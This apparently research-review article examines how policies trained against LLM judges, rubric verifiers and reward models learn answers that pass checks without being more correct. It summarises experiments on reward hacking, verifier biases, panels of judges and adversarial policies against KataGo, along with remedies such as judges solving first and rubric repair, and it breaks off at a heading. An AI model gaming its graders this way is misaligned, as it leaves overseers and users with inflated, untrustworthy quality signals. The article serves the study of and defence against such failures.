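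Twelve pairings can't settle that question, as Wang says. The pairings share judges and policies, so they are not independent observations. Even if they were, the true correlation could lie anywhere between −0.94 and −0.14. Only one judge was smaller than its policy. Every judge answered yes or no without reasoning first, so the study didn't test judges that reason before they answer.

### More convincing answers at the same accuracy

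Wang built on an experiment with larger models in which the policy and the judge were the same model. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, write four answers to each of a set of GSM8K questions and then judge them without seeing the correct answers. When the model accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, Zhou trained it to make answers like the accepted one more likely. Zhou ran two rounds of this process. The model had to answer without first reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy at about a fifth. Zhou measured that accuracy against the known answers, which were not used in training.

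On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%. Accuracy went from 21% to 20%.

The judge was the same model as the policy, so training could have made it more lenient. To control for this, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original judge grade the wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, the frozen judge's false acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89%. The rate rose from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion-parameter version of the model and from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter version, which had the lowest rate of the three before training and the highest after.

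This seems to contradict Wang, whose best judges resisted longest. But Zhou's comparison is small and always paired a larger judge with a larger policy, so it can't isolate the judge's effect. Another of Zhou's experiments does, using selection in place of training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and a judge picked the one it rated best. When the model judged its own programs, the pass rate of the chosen programs exceeded the share that worked by 59 percentage points, compared with 20 points without selection. When the 8-billion-parameter judge chose among the same programs, the gap was smaller, consistent with Wang, but still large at 38 points.

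The solutions the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, so padding can't explain the result. They were cleanly laid out but had wrong arithmetic. In a control that rewarded exact agreement with the known answer, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy barely changed. So the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval, although the small gain in the control shows that training could do little to raise accuracy in this setting. For the policy, most questions were like the unsolvable ones in the worked example.

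The effect doesn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, a model from Google, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

### Why accurate policies showed little effect

Zhou's formula for the gap between pass rate and accuracy explains when a developer should expect trouble. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false acceptance rate and m the share of right answers that the judge wrongly rejects. The judge passes the right answers it doesn't reject and the wrong answers it falsely accepts:

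pass rate = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

The gap grows when wrong answers pass and shrinks when right answers fail. Since f can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. In one of Zhou's runs, a was about 0.20, f had reached 0.91 and m was about 0.035, so the gap was 0.80 × 0.91 − 0.20 × 0.035, or about 0.72 out of a possible 0.80.

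When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its accuracy was 84%, so the judge's pass rate could exceed its accuracy by at most 16 points. After training, the gap was about 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 89% of the model's answers were true before training, and the judge passed slightly fewer answers than were correct.

These results are encouraging about the number of errors, but a small gap does not mean that users can rely on the judge to catch the errors that remain. In the run with 84% accuracy, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

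### Panels and better instructions

A natural precaution against one judge's blind spot is to add other judges. Zhou had the same policy's wrong answers graded by judges that came from other model families and had not been used in the training. The table shows the run in which a panel of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the Llama judge and the Gemma judge performed best. The panel accepted an answer only if all three judges did.

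| Judge | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of three | 44% | 55% |

Over three runs, the panel's false acceptance rate after training averaged 65%. In the run shown, the panel did barely better than the Llama judge alone. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, they would all have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers. The other 8 points came from shared mistakes. Most of the panel's failure therefore came from its members being lenient, and adding equally lenient judges would lower the rate only slowly.

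Zhou also proves a limit on voting. Suppose every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, and each judge's chance of accepting the most plausible wrong answers approaches certainty. Then the panel's chance of accepting those answers also approaches certainty, under any voting rule that follows unanimous votes and never switches from accepting an answer to rejecting it because another judge voted for it. A panel of experts can avoid this only if at least one of them responds to something other than shared plausibility, for example by checking a calculation or opening the cited paper.

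Training against the panel's verdict, which required answers to convince all three judges at once, raised the panel's false acceptance rate from 41% to 73%. The rate for a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change.

Instructions for the judge can change how many answers it accepts without making it better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the coding experiment, the share of selected programs that a Llama judge passed was 11 percentage points lower than the share that worked when its prompt was strict, and 72 points higher when its prompt was lenient.

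*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that raised the score an AI judge gave a system from 23.1% to 80.0% by finding phrasing the judge favoured, with no matching gain in precision. Expert labels don't automatically solve this problem. The researchers also spent six rounds refining a code-quality judge's prompt against 54 repositories that experts had labelled, but that failed too. In their experience, tuning a judge to a small set of examples, in one case a subset of 10, made it agree with those examples rather than with human judgment in general.

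### Answering before grading

Zhou's remedy changes when the judge sees the question as a problem to solve. An obvious first attempt was to instruct the judge to work out the answer itself and to reject when uncertain. On the sample of 128 questions, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required a written commitment:

1. The judge receives the question and the policy's answer, as before.
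2. Before any comparison, it must write down an answer of its own.
3. It accepts the policy's answer only if the two final answers match exactly.

With this procedure, the same judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, and its own answer was right 97% of the time. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished gave almost the same result on the full test set, where the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

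The reason it works is simple. A judge that has reached its own answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, and it can't do that more often than it makes mistakes at all:

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

This judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false acceptance rate could not exceed 7%. The measured rate was lower still because two wrong answers to the same sum usually differ. The formula can also be used to detect a judge that only appears to check. A false acceptance rate of 71.9% is far above 7%, so the policy's answer must have influenced what the judge treated as its own solution.

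Zhou then used the judge's independent solutions as the reward. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, before or after training. This reward prevented training from making errors more convincing, but accuracy stayed about the same, so the policy did not learn to solve more problems.

Part of the improvement may come from extra thinking. In the repetition with Gemma, the ordinary judge had 256 tokens for its verdict, while the judge that solved the problem had 2,048 and could reason first. The remedy also requires a judge that can do the task. In the coding experiment, committing to its own program first cut the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 to 23 points, but raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's gap from 59 to 64 because most of that judge's programs were wrong. The remedy also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, because a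 treatment plan or legal opinion can differ from the expert's own in many harmless ways.

For experts, the bound means that protection ends where they would make the same mistake as the policy. The relevant accuracy is the expert's accuracy on the questions the policy gets wrong, and training can change it by changing which questions those are. Suppose an expert answers 930 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a policy gets 400 wrong, spread evenly. Only 28 of those errors fall on questions the expert also gets wrong. If training removes nine-tenths of the other 372, about 37 remain. On the 70 questions the expert gets wrong, the expert rewards only the mistaken answer, so enough training could teach the policy to repeat it on all 70. The total would fall from 400 errors to 107, but the expert would share about two-thirds of them, up from at most 7% before training.

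People may also abandon their own answer. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the AI system's wrong one. Zhou's rule prevents this because the first answer decides the verdict. But if experts had to follow this rule, they would have to reject good answers that they can often recognise but wouldn't have thought of.

### When a strict judge rejects right answers

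Rejecting correct answers can also do lasting damage. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 814 runs. The models answered short factual questions from memory or replied "I don't know". An accepted answer received a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5.

At its default threshold, a typical judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to admit ignorance. Raising the threshold fixed that, but it also led one of the models, Llama 3.1, to refuse questions it could answer. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama 3.1 answered correctly. The strictest version of one judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, the model replied "I don't know" to 98% of the former-state questions that it had previously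 answered correctly and that were not in the training set. It still answered questions about present-day countries. The model also still knew most of the capitals it refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

To check the cause, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand and kept all other verdicts fixed. With a grader about as lenient as the answer key, the model refused 5% of unseen former-state capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Llama 3.1 also refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted, depending on the judge. The other model, Qwen2.5, refused 31% to 58%.

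When the judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, neither of the two trained models lost any of these capitals. A majority vote of five smaller judges did not prevent the loss, because the judges rated the same answers as doubtful. With that vote, the two models lost 85% and 95% of the capitals they had previously answered correctly.

An expert who doubts a whole class of answers without good reason, such as treatments that use an older drug, could have a similar effect. The policy would stop recommending those treatments even where the expert would have agreed. This wouldn't show up in overall accuracy or the share of refused questions, since both looked normal in the experiment. Yue and Vance tested only short factual answers. When they tried a different task, in which the model had to learn what to refuse, the judges' rejections didn't cluster in the same way.

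Verdicts on single facts carried over to new questions far less. When a judge rewarded a particular wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, with almost no effect on new ones. Correct verdicts also carried over little. Training with the answer key, or with Sonnet as the judge, corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred on new questions. If this holds for human experts, much of what they know about individual facts will improve the model's answers only on the questions they grade.

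In Wang and Zhou's experiments, by contrast, models that learned to get wrong answers accepted could also do so on new problems. This is probably because a convincing layout or a neat chain of steps works for any word problem, while giving the wrong capital for one country doesn't help with the next. Yue and Vance also found that rewarding long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. An expert who is misled by the form of an answer may therefore do wider harm than one who is wrong about a fact.

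### Repair and renewed attack in Go

Developers could find the errors that fool a grader and teach the grader to catch them. The board game Go shows how well such repairs hold up when someone keeps looking for new weaknesses. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It searches through possible continuations before each move, and it plays better when users let it search for longer.

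*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to attack a frozen copy of KataGo, much as a policy trains against a frozen judge. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it won 97.3% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. It won by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, whose safety KataGo misjudged, and then capturing the ring. One of the researchers learned to do this by hand and beat several superhuman programs.

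Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs, each against attackers that trained afresh on the repaired program:

- **Practice on known positions.** KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training, and the new version never lost to the original attacker. A new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. The developer added that attacker's positions too, and yet another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with a very long search.
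- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** In each round, the defender trained against the latest attacker and then a new attacker trained against the defender. The last attacker still won 42% of games against the last defender with a very long search.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The team trained a Go program on a vision transformer, in case the usual type of network was to blame. An adapted attacker beat it in 78% of games.

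A commenter on the forum post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* compared retraining KataGo to squeezing a balloon, suggesting that it only moves the weakness around. The results support this in part. Almost all the reliable new attacks still used rings, in shapes that differed slightly from those in training, so retraining had narrowed the old weakness without removing it. But one attacker used a different method, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at a modest search setting. It is unclear whether retraining created that weakness or only prompted an attacker to find it.

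More search helped KataGo, but not always enough. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, reports that the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games against a defender with little search, but 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. If graders are at all similar, giving them more time per answer may protect against errors that no training course has covered.

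KataGo differs from a human expert in two important ways. First, Tseng and colleagues point out that someone can explain the ring attack to a novice, who can then defend against all its variants, whereas KataGo needed many examples and still failed on rings of a slightly different shape. An expert who understands why an answer fooled them may likewise recognise similar answers. Second, mistakes are easier to detect in Go, because its rules decide who won and so every successful attack showed up as a lost game. When a physician approves a wrong answer, often nothing happens to reveal it.

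Since 2024, nobody seems to have published a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers. In ordinary play, KataGo is still ahead of everyone. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first to beat it in an official game, with a head start of two stones (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). He had lost the first game heavily but won the match 2–1 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*).

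## How expert judgment becomes a reward, and what is lost on the way

Expert judgment usually reaches a policy in training indirectly, through a rubric that a verifier applies or through labels that a reward model is trained to predict.

Each step can add errors:

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| An expert decides what a good answer needs | The expert doesn't know something or doesn't notice it |
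| The expert writes criteria | The criteria are vague or leave out part of what the expert knows |
| A verifier applies the criteria | It credits answers that don't meet them or rejects answers that do |
| A reward model imitates experts' labels | It averages away disagreements or learns surface cues instead of the experts' reasons |
| The policy trains on the score | Answers that benefit from any of these errors become more common |

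Hiring better experts directly improves only the judgments. If the steps that turn those judgments into a reward lose what the experts noticed, the policy trains as if a weaker grader had judged its answers.

### From criteria to a score

In its general form, a rubric reward adds up the answer's score on each criterion, multiplied by that criterion's weight, as Shan and Shao (2026) explain in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version in which the verifier answers only yes or no. Undesirable features have negative weights, and an answer earns the points for avoiding them:

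reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided, ignoring the minus sign) ÷ (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever, and a physician has written four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer do this? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a feverish baby under three months needs emergency care | +5 | Yes | 5 |
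| Asks how old the child is | +3 | No | 0 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin | −5 | No | 5 |

The answer earns 12 of 15 points, a reward of 0.80. HealthBench instead subtracts points for undesirable features and divides the total by only the points available for desirable ones. It would give this answer 7 out of 10, or 2 out of 10 if the answer also recommended aspirin.

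Now suppose the answer says only that babies can become ill quickly, and the verifier counts this as the warning about emergency care. The answer deserves 7 of 15 points, or 0.47, but still gets 0.80. If it also gives a wrong dose of paracetamol, the score doesn't change, because no criterion mentions doses. A perfect verifier would mark the warning as missing, but it still wouldn't penalize the wrong dose.

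Only differences between scores matter in GRPO, the training method in most of the experiments below. The policy writes several answers to the same question, often 16, and the training program makes those that score above the group's average more probable. If none of the 16 recommends aspirin, the aspirin criterion has no influence, and the other three determine which answers become more probable. The policy can exploit a lenient verifier only if the leniency raises some answers' scores more than others, so equal leniency towards all 16 does no harm.

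### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, and OpenAI has since published HealthBench Professional, a version about clinicians' own questions. Its 525 cases come from an initial 15,079 conversations (*MDIA*, 2026). Each case has its own physician-written rubric, and the scoring adjusts for answer length (*InclusionMed*, 2026).

Physicians' own answers scored 43.7 on these rubrics, compared with 59.0 for a version of ChatGPT built for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The product's answers may be better, but a rubric also rewards covering everything on its list, which chatbots do more readily than busy doctors. The gap alone therefore doesn't show whose answers would serve patients better.

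Researchers use expert rubrics for training as well as testing. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes training on expert rubrics with 10 to 40 criteria per question. The experts check how leading models score on each question and adjust it until it is suitably hard. But most of the training work that *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) lists uses rubrics written by models, and uses expert rubrics or standard benchmarks only to measure the result.

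Model-written rubrics omit some of what an expert would include. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* cites an accuracy gap of roughly 27 points between human and model-written rubrics when the same judge applies both. In an example from *RubricBench* (2026), a user asked for a program that couldn't work as requested. The human rubric required the answer to admit this, but the model-written rubric checked for particular software libraries and for completeness. It therefore accepted a misleading answer that looked complete and rejected an honest one that worked within its stated limits. Training on the model-written rubric would penalize the policy for admitting a problem.

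Models also tend to write down what an expert would check but leave out the expected answer. In finance, the existing rubric generators that *FinAutoRubric* (2026) tested named most of the experts' criteria without the expected values. A verifier using the criterion "states the company's revenue growth" must already know the right figure, while "states that revenue grew by 12%" includes it. The paper's own generator supplied both the criterion and the value for 41% to 81% of the experts' criteria, depending on the benchmark.

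*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had graders score 490 pairs of medical answers, one correct and one containing a false claim. When the false claim was hard to spot, removing the criteria that best distinguished the answers raised the share of tied scores from 3.6% to 39%. The paper concludes that specific criteria help mainly when they give the grader concrete facts to check. Even the best combinations of rubric and grader did not reliably catch the hard-to-spot claims.

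A common compromise is to have a model draft the rubric and a clinician correct it. How much expertise this adds depends on the clinician. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), which covered 230 hospital cases, clinicians in a spine group edited the drafts heavily, while those in an obesity group accepted almost every criterion unchanged. The obesity drafts may have been better, or those clinicians may have read them less critically, but in either case a developer could describe both sets of rubrics as expert-approved.

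Scoring code can also lose information. In 115 of the 525 HealthBench Professional cases, the user sends a follow-up message that refines the question. *MDIA* reports that the reference scoring code gives the answering model only the user's last message, so the model never sees context that the physicians' criteria assume. In training, a mistake like this would penalise the policy for missing things it had no way to know.

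### What labels keep of an expert's judgment

Labels have a different weakness because a reward model trained on them learns what graders prefer on average. Suppose ten specialists compare a right answer with a wrong one. Only two notice the error, and the other eight prefer the wrong answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this 80% preference makes the wrong answer's reward higher by ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.4. The two specialists who noticed the error reduce this difference but can't reverse it. If one of them had written a rubric criterion about the error, every answer containing it would have lost points.

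MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two experts who had passed a screening. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons.

Jha tested whether experts and crowdworkers differ as groups by looking at the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these comparisons. They preferred opposite answers on 9.2% of the comparisons, and the remaining disagreements involved ties. These are probably the easier comparisons, so the groups may well differ more often on the others.

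Jha then asked three AI judges to compare a sample of the same answers. The judges had no rubric and no labels to learn from. Each saw every pair in both orders, because AI judges often favour an answer for its position. The table covers the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict both times:

| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
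| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

All three automated judges agreed more with the crowd's majority than with the experts'. If a developer hired experts to choose the training questions and write a few examples, but used one of these judges to grade, the verdicts would be closer to what untrained people prefer, and the grading would lose part of what the experts added.

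The effect is modest. Jha's main planned analysis, which included all the pairs, found smaller gaps of 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, two of which are statistically hard to distinguish from zero. The most consistent judges leaned towards the crowd the least, which Jha can't explain. One possible explanation is that developers train these judges on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha had no information about their training data.

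The study has no ground truth, so a judge that agrees with the crowd isn't necessarily wrong. It also didn't train a policy. Jha only conjectures that reward models would inherit the same differences between groups of graders.

Average scores can hide how much the choice of graders matters. Ranking the six models by the experts' labels gave the same order as ranking them by the crowd's, but Jha estimates that with ten models, switching groups would change the order 86% of the time. Training uses the individual verdicts, where the groups differ most, rather than the ranking.

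### Agreement with physicians on ordinary answers

Developers usually check a verifier by comparing its decisions with those of experts. HealthBench includes 60,896 decisions by physicians about whether an answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two physicians. GPT-4.1, which HealthBench uses as its grader, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

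Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would hardly help, because differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context and ambiguous wording mattered more, multiplying the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. So some of the disagreement seems to come from the information physicians were given rather than from the difficulty of medicine. But these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest was specific to the case.

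In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, the hard cases often involved broadly plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which patients shouldn't take a drug. A reader who knows medicine can fill in what is missing, but the verifier has to check whether it is in the answer.

A verifier that matches physicians' grades on ordinary answers may still be easy to exploit, because researchers measure that agreement on answers from models that were not optimised against the verifier.

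### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger but costs more to run. The two runs were otherwise identical.

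The main experiment tests what happens when a model applies a given rubric. It doesn't test expert-written criteria, because the rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection produced automatically from reference answers.

Before training, the two verifiers looked similar on medical answers that experts had graded. They scored 76.3 and 80.2 for agreement with the experts, where 100 is perfect. A developer might reasonably have chosen the cheaper one.

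To detect undeserved credit, the researchers had three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, apply the same rubrics to the same answers. This panel played no part in the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just started to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
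|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% at first, 65% at the end | 15–21% throughout |
| Science | 63% at first, 75% at the end | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel considered about two-thirds of the policy's newly gained credit undeserved. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise in undeserved credit, so the problem wasn't limited to small models.

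The weak verifier's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off, so the total amount of undeserved credit must have grown. The rising share of undeserved new credit would not establish this alone, because the share could also rise if the policy had run out of real improvements. On HealthBench, whose physicians' criteria were not used in the training, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 and then lost about a quarter of its gain. The one trained with the strong verifier reached 0.316 at the last check and kept nearly all of its gain.

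### The kinds of mistake verifiers made

The researchers collected 53,447 cases of undeserved credit from the four runs and sorted them by what had gone wrong:

| Kind of mistake | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion required several things, and the answer contained only some |
| Implicit content treated as explicit | 34.6% | The verifier filled in a claim or reason that the answer didn't state |
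| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The answer covered a related idea or the right topic, but not the required point |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both. They also barely changed during training or between medicine and science. If a stronger verifier had pushed the policy's errors towards a particular blind spot, one kind should have become a larger share. At this level, the result suggests that errors were removed rather than moved.

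The test is incomplete, though, because its categories describe the logic of a mistake, not its subject or how hard it is to notice. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence description of each mistake, under instructions to leave out all medical or scientific content, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The categories therefore wouldn't show a shift from wrong doses to outdated guidelines. The count also includes only mistakes that each run's own verifier made and the whole panel caught. It doesn't show how many of the weak verifier's answers would have fooled the strong one, which a direct test of displacement would need.

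Developers don't always have a panel to tell them when training has stopped helping. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the policy:

1. The policy answers questions with the rubric in view.
2. The researchers calculate how probable those answers are for the policy with the rubric in view, and how probable they are without it.
3. The difference shows how far the policy's ordinary answers still are from the ones it writes when it knows the criteria.

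If training works, the difference shrinks. With the weak verifier, it stopped shrinking midway through training, at about the time the panel's scores peaked. Across the four runs, its correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. A developer could use this signal to decide when to stop training. But its target is answers written to the rubric, so it can't be used to find what the rubric leaves out.

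### Errors outside the rubric

With the strong verifier, the policy improved by the rubric's standards. To test whether its answers had become better overall, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three panel models compare them with the original model's answers on 500 medical questions, first with the rubric and then without it.

With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The judges without a rubric also rated particular qualities from 1 to 7. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, for which physicians had written the rubrics:

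| Quality | Change on questions with generated rubrics | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |

Factual correctness dropped substantially, from 4.85 to 4.00, on a scale where 5 means one or two wrong claims and 3 means three or four.

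The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or clear formatting, while less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other undesirable content. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more claims, including more wrong ones. As the policy met more of the criteria for including things, the number of wrong claims tended to rise, but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed.

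This is close to displacement. Compared with the original model, the rubric score rose but errors increased in areas the rubric didn't cover, which fits the theory that qualities missing from an objective suffer when they compete with those included. A stronger verifier reduced this damage as well as the mistakes within the rubric. In medicine, overall quality as judged without the rubric fell by 2.26 points under the weak verifier and by 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

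Expert-written rubrics may do better. In HealthBench, 22.5% of the weight is for avoiding undesirable content. Judges with and without the physicians' rubrics preferred the same answer in 58.5% of clear cases, compared with 27.8% for the generated rubrics. The decline in quality was also smaller. But the policy had not trained on the physicians' criteria, so this comparison can't show whether it would learn to satisfy them just as mechanically if it did.

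A quality can decline even when the rubric includes it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, divided rubrics into separate qualities and found that some scores fell systematically while the total rose. If one quality is easier to improve than another, the policy can lose points on the harder one and still raise its total score.

The exact figures from Mahmoud and colleagues warrant caution. The panel consists of models, which may share mistakes with one another and with the verifiers. Its agreement with medical and science experts was in the usual range for two human experts, but that check used answers from GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies. The researchers also ran each training setup only once.

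The judges without a rubric had instructions to score conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several mistakes, which may have favoured the original model. Most physicians would probably agree with that preference, but judges without the instruction might have scored the longer answers higher. The increase in wrong claims doesn't depend on that instruction, although that count also came from a model.

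### Which biases a policy finds first

In ordinary training, a verifier has many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly when the policy starts to exploit any of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a set-up called CHERRL to make this visible. They start with a model that grades answers by a rubric, then add a bonus whenever the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature:

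training score = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried four features: certain words, phrases that bless the user, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid format. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on HealthBench and on instruction-following tasks called VerInstruct. Because they knew the score without the bonus, they could see when training began to increase the bonus instead of improving the answers.

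It did so in six of eight runs. The other two runs rewarded blessings in VerInstruct and the rigid format in HealthBench. The researchers think these behaviors were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover in time.

Among the other six, the delay depended on whether the feature tended to accompany good answers early in training. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which compares the odds that a good answer has the feature with the odds that a bad one does. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in bad answers.

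| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy exploited features sooner when their ratio was higher. When a feature accompanies good answers, training makes it more common even without the bonus, so the policy has more chances to learn that the feature raises its reward. When a feature mostly accompanies bad answers, the bonus first has to outweigh their low scores. The Price equation describes this relation.

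After that, exploitation grew faster for features the model could produce more easily. When asked for each feature directly, Qwen3-4B produced the words, blessings and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the rigid format only 66% of the time. The format also spread far more slowly, taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

The policy found the bonus for self-praise last, but training with that bonus still lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4.

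For expert graders, this suggests looking first at cues that good answers share. Accurate medical answers often cite research, so a verifier that rewards any citation has a bias that the policy can find early and, because invented citations are easy to write, exploit quickly. A bias towards an unusual format would matter less, at least at first. This extrapolates from six runs of one small model with deliberately crude features. An expert's blind spot is usually subtler than a bonus for blessing the user, so it may be harder for the policy to find.

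### Repairing rubrics before training

One way to strengthen a rubric is to find and fix its flaws before the policy exploits them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write an answer that met every criterion but was still bad. A second model checked that the defect was real and serious. A third revised the rubric so that the answer lost points, and a fourth checked that the revision hadn't spoiled the other criteria. They repeated this for up to seven rounds.

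In one example, the question is what the capital of France is, and the rubric requires only "Paris". An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks under this rubric, but not under the revised one, which also requires the correct continent. In another example, the criterion requires a definition of convergence but doesn't include the correct one, so a wrong definition passes.

On nine test sets of paired answers, the original model-written rubrics scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time. The repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria barely grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists. The gain also depended on having the attacking model write an actual bad answer, since accuracy reached only 71.7% when it just described possible defects.

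Training on the repaired rubrics also produced better policies, with the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. These included every comparison that controlled for length or style, so the gains didn't come only from longer answers. However, the tasks were mostly general chat, and another model judged the results.

The process ran without human experts. A defect stays in the rubric if the model that checks the attacks doesn't recognise it. A developer could ask a specialist to do that check, which would use expert time on the answers most likely to fool the verifier. But any defect the specialist doesn't recognise would still stay in the rubric.

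### Changing the reward during training

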